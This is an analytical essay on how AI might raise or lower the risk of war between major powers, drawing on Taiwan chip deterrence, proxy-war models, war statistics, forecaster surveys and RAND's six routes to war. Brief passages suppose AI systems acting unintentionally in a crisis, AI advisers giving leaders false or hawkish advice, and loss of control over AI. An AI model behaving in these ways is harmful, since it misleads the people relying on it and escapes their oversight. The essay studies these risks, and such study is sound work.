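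A war to deny chips to America would work slowly, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running. Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power and add 100 a year, while Chinese companies have 15 and add 15. After two years America would have 300 units and China 45, a ratio of nearly 7 to 1. If a war cut America's additions to 10 a year and left China's unchanged, America would have 120 units and China 45, or about 2.7 to 1. China would have fought a nuclear power and narrowed the gap without closing it. The war would probably also cut off China's own chip plants from their foreign suppliers.

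There is little sign that chips dominate Chinese or American thinking about an invasion of Taiwan. When American officials explained to Reuters why they thought an invasion was unlikely before 2028, they mentioned China's military readiness and Taiwan's election, but not the chip factories. America's commitment to Taiwan also did not begin with chips, since President Harry Truman sent the US Navy to protect the island in 1950, 37 years before TSMC existed. Chips may still matter indirectly by affecting whether the United States would intervene, which Beijing watches closely.

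The shield offers least protection against a blockade. Taiwan imports almost 98 percent of its energy, so China could stop the factories without damaging them by turning back fuel ships. It could later let fuel through again and get the chips. In 2021 the scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan deter an invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants itself. That threat would be hard to believe in a blockade, because Taiwan could still hope to negotiate and would need its main industry afterwards.

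### How likely do officials think an invasion is?

Official American assessments of the risk of a near-term invasion became calmer between 2025 and 2026. Late in 2025 the Pentagon said China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). *Chapter 11* (2025), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, warned that new landing ships and mobile piers had made China better able to invade or blockade the island "with little advance warning". The commission saw no sign of an imminent attack, but said America could no longer assume it would have ample time to prepare (Taipei Times (2025)).

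In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) quotes the agencies' view that Chinese officials see an invasion as "extremely challenging", with a high risk of failure. By October, officials told Reuters that an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely. An anti-corruption campaign had left only two active members, including Xi Jinping, on the seven-member commission that runs China's armed forces. But the officials thought the risk might rise if Taiwan's ruling party, which champions a separate identity from China, won again in 2028.

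These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the warnings mostly concern what China will be *able* to do, while the calmer ones concern what it *plans* to do. Plans can change faster than military capabilities. Brent Sadler, a retired US Navy captain, told Fox News that "Intentions can change in a New York second" (Fox News' *US intel softens on China threat, says no Taiwan invasion planned*). *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) points to years of work on hardened air bases, a growing missile force and ferries that can launch armoured vehicles.

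Taiwan also faces dangers short of invasion. In November 2026 the commission called the next 24 months critical. It said the risk of a blockade, or of a "quarantine" in which China would control shipping to the island, could grow if Beijing lost confidence in political pressure (UDN's *美國會獨立機構報告示警：兩岸關係發展 未來2年是關鍵* (2026)). None of these published judgements includes a numerical probability.

### From a small war to a large one

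Taiwan is one of many places where a conflict involving a smaller state could draw in major powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that researchers have focused on direct confrontation between the major powers and neglected such conflicts. They describe three ways smaller wars could lead to a great-power war: proxy wars, a loss of trust, and the testing of new weapons.

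For the first route, they multiply four quantities: the number of smaller wars, the chance that major powers back opposing sides, the chance that this pushes them towards a direct clash, and the chance that efforts to calm the situation fail. They give no numerical estimates, but an example shows how the formula works. Suppose there are 60 wars in a year, major powers take opposing sides in 5 percent of them, 10 percent of those become dangerous, and diplomacy fails in 5 percent of the dangerous cases. The risk of a great-power war is then

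60 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.015,

or about 1.5 percent a year. If AI raised the three percentages to 6, 12 and 7, the risk would double to about 3 percent. Diplomacy matters especially, because a fall in its success rate from 95 to 90 percent would double the risk by itself.

### Proxy wars

In a proxy war, an outside power backs one side instead of fighting its rival directly. Kempkey and colleagues name three current danger spots. In the South China Sea, Chinese ships harass Philippine ships near Second Thomas Shoal, and the United States has a treaty to defend the Philippines. At least six foreign states support one side or the other in Sudan's civil war. In the conflict between India and Pakistan, the United States has grown closer to India, while China backs Pakistan.

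AI could make outside powers more willing to get involved, because autonomous weapons and shared intelligence make help cheaper and easier to deny. It could also make involvement more dangerous, since a proxy's autonomous drone might mistake an American ship for a local one and attack it. Fake recordings could make it harder for the powers to agree on what had happened. Rendall and colleagues warn that third parties could also use AI for deception, so a small state losing a war might fabricate an atrocity to bring its patron in.

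The main evidence against this route is the Cold War, when dozens of proxy wars led to no direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high but leaders managed it, and that AI may reduce what they relied on, such as time to think and the freedom to disown a proxy's actions. This is possible, but some of their evidence is not about proxy wars. The 1,152 false alarms they cite from American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984 are evidence of faulty warnings, not of pressure from smaller wars. They also cite a study of 58 attempts to protect an ally, in which deterrence failed 41 percent of the time. But the study counted deterrence as failing when the attacker went ahead, whether or not great powers fought each other, and many of the cases predate nuclear weapons.

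Their figure of zero may also be too reassuring. By their own account, the Korean War began between two small states, and Chinese and American armies were soon fighting each other. Soviet pilots also secretly fought American ones. If China counted as a great power in 1950, the Cold War record contains one great-power war rather than none. One in about 40 proxy wars would be a rate of 2.5 percent per war, which is not negligible.

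However, they exaggerate what is new when they write that India and Pakistan have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. In the 1971 war, the Soviet Union supported India, while China and the United States leaned towards Pakistan, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal. That war ended within two weeks and did not spread to the patrons.

### Lost trust

Smaller wars can also damage relations between major powers that are far from the fighting. In the Sahel, a region south of the Sahara, military governments expelled French troops and turned to Russian paramilitaries. Armenia moved away from Russia after Azerbaijan's attack in 2023, when Russia was busy fighting in Ukraine. New partnerships like these are untested, so a rival may probe them to see whether the new patron will fight.

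Kempkey and colleagues treat this effect as a multiplier on the existing risk of war. If the major powers have one serious crisis a decade, and each crisis has a 5 percent chance of ending in war, the risk is 0.5 percent a year. A multiplier of 1.2 raises it to 0.6 percent. The increase is small, but it would apply to every crisis between the major powers, including one over Taiwan.

Here AI mainly makes disinformation easier to produce. In a crisis, a government might have to decide within hours whether a video of a massacre is real. States can also set bad precedents with AI-enabled weapons, for instance by getting used to arming militias with drones that choose their own targets.

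The evidence is thinner than for proxy wars. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that much of the research on disinformation concerns people within a country, and they assume that it also applies to relations between governments. But governments, unlike most citizens, can check a video against satellite images and reports from their own spies. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. He denied it almost at once, and it had little effect. A better fake might do more harm, but methods of marking authentic recordings are improving too. The changes of alliance in the Sahel and Armenia had little to do with AI.

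### Weapons tests and arms races

AI plays the largest part in the third route. In a smaller war, armed forces can test new weapons against a real enemy, and other countries copy what works. Kempkey and colleagues report that the war in Ukraine cut the time it takes to develop such weapons from years to months. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea now exchange battlefield lessons, and armies elsewhere are spending more on drones and defences against them.

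It is less clear that this makes a great-power war more likely. Past arms races have been associated with a higher risk of war mainly between countries that were already rivals, as the United States and China are. But that link may exist because countries that expect to fight buy more weapons. Kempkey and colleagues also cite Paul Scharre's view that military AI spending is growing too slowly to count as an arms race. They call the resulting increase in risk uncertain and "possibly modest".

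The lessons can also discourage an attack. In Ukraine, cheap drones have made it extremely dangerous to advance with massed tanks. An invasion fleet crossing the 130-kilometre-wide strait to Taiwan would have even less cover. The House Select Committee on China says leaders in the region believe Beijing is using the outcome in Ukraine to estimate what it would lose by invading. But according to The Straits Times, an American official said China had learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that it must move fast once an invasion begins. Beijing may therefore wait longer before attacking, but if it does attack, diplomats will have less time to stop the war from growing.

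### Why the war in Ukraine did not widen

Both armies in Ukraine have used AI-enabled weapons. Russia's Lancet drone carries an Nvidia computer that recognises targets in the last part of its flight. In 2024 Ukraine's Avengers system was finding about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone video. The United States and its allies armed Ukraine, and China supplied an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Yet Russia and NATO did not fight each other in the first four years of the war.

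Nuclear weapons were probably the main reason. They kept NATO from sending troops, and Russia did not bomb the depots in Poland through which much of Ukraine's aid passed. The United States also increased its help in steps, so each government could see how the other reacted before going further. It did not allow Ukraine to fire longer-range American missiles into Russia until November 2024, more than two and a half years into the war.

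Leaders also took time to investigate accidents. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and early reports blamed Russia. Within a day, Polish and American leaders said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Luck had also helped two months earlier, when a Russian pilot fired at a British reconnaissance aircraft over the Black Sea, apparently because he misunderstood an order, but the missile missed.

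AI is unlikely to remove the first of these restraints soon, but it could weaken the habit of investigating before reacting. The war in Ukraine has not tested this danger much, because AI-enabled weapons operated mostly near the front line, where NATO had no combat units. In a war over Taiwan, American and Chinese ships might be within range of each other's autonomous weapons from the first day. A mistaken attack could kill Americans or Chinese, and automated retaliation could leave no time to investigate.

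### How much does AI add?

Someone might object that nearly all these dangers would exist without AI. States have fought through proxies for centuries. In 2024, the world had 61 wars and smaller armed conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946, and AI did not cause most of them.

This objection is right about where the conflicts come from, but that doesn't mean AI adds little risk. The formula for proxy wars multiplies its quantities together. If the example had 40 wars a year instead of 60, the risk would be 1 percent without AI and 2 percent with it, so AI would add 1 percentage point. With 60 wars, it adds 1.5 points. More conflicts with causes other than AI make AI's contribution larger, because they create more occasions on which a faster weapon or a convincing fake could do harm.

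The size of that contribution is a guess. Kempkey and colleagues stress that they are more confident that smaller wars raise the risk than about by how much. They also stress that AI could improve early warning and communication. If AI raised diplomacy's success rate from 95 to 97 percent and changed nothing else, the risk in the example would fall from 1.5 to 0.9 percent.

AI has probably added little to the risk of war over Taiwan so far, since officials attribute Beijing's caution to its generals and Taiwan's voters rather than to chips. AI would add more to that risk if Chinese leaders became convinced that whichever side had the most advanced chips would soon dominate the other, while export controls still kept those chips from China and most of the factories were still in Taiwan.

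## How likely an AI-related war is

To estimate AI's net effect on the risk of war, we first need an estimate of the risk without AI, and history is the obvious source.

### How often major powers have fought

From the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 to the Korean armistice in 1953, major powers fought about eight wars against each other, or one every 17 years. The eight are the Crimean War, France against Austria in 1859, Prussia against Austria in 1866 and against France in 1870, Russia against Japan in 1904, the two world wars, and Korea. A stricter count would leave out the Russo-Japanese War and Korea, because it is doubtful that Japan and China were major powers at the time. No such war has occurred in the 73 years since the armistice.

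If these wars came at random at the old rate, the chance of 73 years without one would be only about 1.5 percent, which suggests that something changed. But choosing a period to test because it was quiet makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The chance of a gap this long somewhere between 1815 and 2026 is higher, up to about 13 percent. The lower figure still deserves some weight, because nuclear weapons gave a reason to expect a change at about that time.

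Graham Allison's count is more alarming. In 2017 he listed 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. That 75 percent rate is a poor forecast for China and the United States, because all 12 wars began before anyone had nuclear weapons, and neither of his two cases since 1945 has led to war. Critics also dispute his choice of cases.

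### Is the long peace a real change?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the years since 1945 "the long peace". The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), treats them as part of a much longer decline in violence, often measuring wars by the share of the population they killed. He attributes the peace to democracy, trade and changing attitudes, and little of it to nuclear weapons.

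*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), a statistical study by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset, suggests that the chance of a large war between states has not changed in 200 years. His *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) explains the test, which uses data on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Above about 7,000 deaths, the sizes of the wars fit a power law, in which the chance that a war kills more than *x* soldiers falls in proportion to *x*^−0.53. A war ten times as deadly is therefore only about 3.4 times as rare. Under this pattern, it is normal for a long run of small wars to be followed by one that dwarfs them all.

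Clauset counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers, which puts it in the top quarter of the 95 wars he studied. Large wars began about every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939, but only every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To see whether luck could explain the difference, he simulated many alternative histories that kept the wars' real starting dates but drew their sizes at random from the full historical list. About 62 percent of these histories contained a period at least as long as 1940 to 2003 with as few large wars. On this model, the lower rate of large wars would have to last about another century to be clear evidence of a change.

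This doesn't prove that nothing changed. Clauset acknowledges that 95 wars are too few to detect a modest improvement, and a stricter comparison is less favorable to his view. At the pre-1940 rate, the 64 years to 2003 should have had roughly ten large wars, and the chance of five or fewer is about 6 percent.

Clauset and Pinker also measure different things. Pinker divides war deaths by world population. Clauset objects that this assumes more people in Canada would mean more violence in a war in Yemen. Population has grown so much that this method nearly always makes violence appear to fall. The objection is fair if we want to know how often large wars happen, but Pinker's measure is better for estimating how likely an average person is to die in one.

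Clauset's test includes every war between states, which is its main weakness when applied to the United States and China. He notes that peace among the mainly European powers may have coincided with more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, leaving the world total unchanged, so a real change among major powers might not show up in that total. In Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset says the peace must last another 100 to 140 years before war sizes and dates alone could show that it is a real change, but that a model that included who fought, where and why might need less time.

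In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured how often states used force, relative to the number of pairs that could realistically fight each other. He found no long-term decline in this rate, which fell only after the Cold War. Wars had also become no less likely to grow very deadly once they began. He attributed periods of peace to international orders, which are groups of states that accept common rules. States within one order rarely fight each other, but rival orders may clash. If he is right, peace between France and Germany is weak evidence that the United States and China will stay at peace, because they disagree about many of the rules.

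Clauset's model implies a 43 percent chance per century, or roughly 0.56 percent a year, of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. This estimate is probably too high if nuclear weapons have made major powers more careful. But the model counts only soldiers' deaths, and a nuclear war would mostly kill civilians.

A small war between major powers might also become a large one. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) used yearly death counts from 1946 to 2008 to study how wars grow. It found that fighting was about as likely to become ten times deadlier from one year to the next as to become a tenth as deadly. The largest civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states carried a persistent risk of further escalation. This fits poorly with the theory that each side learns its true strength by fighting, which leads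 to a settlement. However, the evidence on wars between states is thin, with only 97 yearly changes from 18 wars, none of them between two nuclear-armed major powers.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can take account of things that war statistics leave out, such as Taiwan's elections or the state of China's army. In a survey published in February 2025, the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, surveyed roughly 350 strategists and other experts, and 40 percent expected another world war within ten years. The survey defined a world war as a conflict among great powers on several fronts. The 40 percent is the share of respondents who expected a war, which can differ greatly from the probability of one. If every respondent had put the chance at 45 percent, for example, none of them would have expected a war.

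In an October 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of predictions, gave 1 percent. Spread evenly over the period, these chances come to about 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year. The estimates cover a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, but not a war between major powers that stays conventional.

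Neither survey measures how much AI changes the likelihood of war. Forecasters would need to answer two questions, such as how likely a war between the United States and China is by 2040 if AI automates most research by 2035, and how likely it is if AI does not. Even the difference between their answers could mislead, because an intense rivalry might both speed up AI and make war more likely. To separate the two effects, forecasters would have to imagine the same rivalry with slower AI, and nobody could check their answers because only one of the two scenarios will happen.

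The Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses to express how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe, is even less help because its minutes don't correspond to probabilities. In 2026 it moved to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest ever, which AI Frontiers connects with fears about AI in nuclear decisions. After the Cuban missile crisis, it stood at 12 minutes before midnight.

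### Six routes to war and the case against them

The most direct sceptical case comes from four RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak. Their article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2025. The six are:

1. AI gives a state such an advantage that its leaders see a new opportunity for aggression.
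2. A state attacks to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage.
3. AI lowers the human and material costs of war, so that aggression looks cheaper.
4. AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders turn to aggression abroad to deflect anger at home.
5. A military AI system does something nobody intended, and this starts or worsens a crisis.
6. AI advisers give leaders false or very hawkish advice.

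Burdette and colleagues conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. Institutions, human oversight and crisis management limit the danger further.

Nuclear deterrence is the strongest reason to doubt that the first and third routes would lead to war, because a stronger army and cheaper drones do not protect the attacker's cities from nuclear retaliation. An AI lead may also bring less power than its owner hopes. Matan Chorev, who directs RAND's work on global risks, expects in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* that major powers will struggle to turn AI advantages into dominance, because they will still depend on others for resources and markets. But a leader can start a war over an advantage that turns out to be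 useless. According to Brookings, the United States wrongly expected helicopters and strategic bombing to defeat the Viet Cong.

Deterrence offers less protection against the second route, since a government may attack because it expects to lose its deterrent. Under RAND's framework for preventive attacks, such an attack still looks unlikely while Chinese officials remain sceptical about AGI.

The fourth route is upheaval at home. The theory that leaders in trouble start wars as a distraction is old, but political scientists have found only mixed evidence for it. Even Argentina's generals did not expect Britain to fight when they seized the Falklands. A leader who wants a distraction has little reason to choose a nuclear power as an opponent. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel found in 2005 that China had often responded to unrest by compromising in territorial disputes, because it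 wanted its neighbours' help in restoring control. Taiwan might be an exception, since compromising there could make the unrest worse.

Whether the fifth and sixth routes lead to war depends on whether people catch the machines' mistakes. The record of past accidents is encouraging, but human oversight and crisis management take time, and faster weapons would leave less of it. AI could therefore weaken some of the restraints that Burdette and colleagues rely on. The article's conclusion is persuasive if those restraints stay as strong as they were. Its wording is also consistent with AI making a war over Taiwan somewhat more likely without directly triggering it.

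Other authors are more worried. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang among those who think preventive conflict is most likely, and Burdette and colleagues among those who think it is least likely, though the two views are partly compatible. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* predicts that the danger will rise while AI is improving rapidly. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks its rival can almost neutralise its deterrent.

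RAND's researchers stress different parts of the problem. *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025), which RAND published a few weeks after the "Six Ways" article, says that the prospect of AGI could increase the risk of competition escalating into conflict. The two claims are compatible, because a risk can rise and still be low. But several of the most reassuring studies come from RAND and share authors, so they are less independent than their number suggests.

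### A worked example

As an illustration, assume the yearly chance of war between major powers is 0.5 percent, which is close to the rate in Clauset's model for a war on the scale of the Second World War. The chance of at least one war in ten years is then 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9 percent. If AI raises the yearly chance by half, to 0.75 percent, the ten-year chance becomes 1 − 0.9925^10, or about 7.3 percent, an increase of about 2.4 percentage points. The chance of peace would still be above 90 percent, so we would learn little from ten peaceful years about whether the estimate was right.

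The increase can matter a great deal because a war could become nuclear and kill far more people. If a conventional war would kill 1 million people and a nuclear one 100 million, and one in ten wars between major powers became nuclear, the average war would kill 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 million. An extra 2.4 percentage points of risk would then mean about 257,000 more expected deaths, over nine tenths of them from nuclear war. If only one war in a hundred became nuclear, the extra expected deaths would fall to about 47,000.

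The table shows how AI would change the ten-year risk under other assumptions.

| Yearly chance of war without AI | AI cuts it by a fifth | AI raises it by half | AI triples it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.2 points | +0.5 points | +2.0 points |
| 0.5% | −1.0 points | +2.4 points | +9.1 points |
| 2% | −3.4 points | +8.0 points | +27.8 points |

The 73 years without a war between major powers don't establish which row is right. A stretch that long would have been 93 percent likely at a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, 69 percent likely at 0.5 percent and 23 percent likely at 2 percent. The record therefore counts somewhat against the 2 percent row, but it hardly distinguishes the other two.

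The columns are harder still, because nobody has measured AI's effect and no past crisis involved AGI. Researchers could study parts of that effect, for example by comparing how officials with and without AI advisers handle the same simulated crisis. But they would then have to judge how often real crises will occur and how closely real leaders will behave like the participants. They would also have to subtract the wars that better monitoring or advice might prevent, which don't appear in the historical record.

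The effect may also change from year to year. If the yearly risk is 0.5 percent for eight years but jumps to 5 percent during two years of very rapid AI progress, the ten-year risk is about 13 percent, and most of it falls in those two years. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that AI's effect on stability may change as people gain knowledge of and experience with these systems. A calm decade of slow AI progress would therefore be weak evidence about the risk of war during rapid progress.

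### Compared with other dangers from AI

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon considers small groups a greater danger than war between major powers. He warns that AGI could help such groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, or run campaigns of mass subversion that break down trust within a society.

Part of the reason is the number of possible attackers. Only a few governments could start a war between major powers, and each would risk its own country by doing so. If AI enabled 1,000 groups to build a weapon of mass destruction, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of using it in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 9.5 percent a year. Most such attacks would kill far fewer people than a nuclear war, but a contagious disease might kill a comparable number. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the 20th century.

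In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Jeff Alstott says that the return of smallpox keeps him up at night, because a lack of knowledge has historically been the barrier to biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax in 1993 harmed nobody. It turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway in 1995. An AI that corrected the cult's mistakes might have made the anthrax attacks far worse. Still, expert advice doesn't provide a laboratory or practical skill, so this danger also depends on how much an AI's advice would help, which is hard to measure.

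Loss of control over AI is the other main risk that competes for attention. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the likelihood of several dangers by 2100. The table shows their median estimates.

| Danger by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 12% | 2.1% |
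| Nuclear weapons kill more than a tenth of humanity | 8% | 4% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The experts ranked AI above nuclear weapons as a cause of mass death, while the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons higher. Both groups thought AI was the more likely cause of extinction, since some people would probably survive even a very large nuclear war. None of these figures is specific to nuclear wars that would begin because of AI.

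More recent estimates are no better supported. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 10 percent. According to Digi24's *Cine câștigă în domeniul IA, câștigă totul*, other researchers objected that no analysis was solid enough to support such a figure. The same objection applies to any precise estimate of the chance of an AI-related war.

Rivalry between major powers can also make the other dangers worse, even without fighting. Benjamin Boudreaux, who spoke on the same panel as Alstott, worried that international competition over AI would make it harder to respond to another pandemic. RAND argues that neither the United States nor China can manage the misuse of AGI alone. One danger can also lead to another. In 2020 some American and Chinese officials blamed each other's country for the Covid-19 pandemic, although there was no proof that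 anyone had released the virus deliberately. An outbreak of a clearly engineered disease would raise far worse suspicions, and each government would have to decide whether a small group or its rival was responsible.
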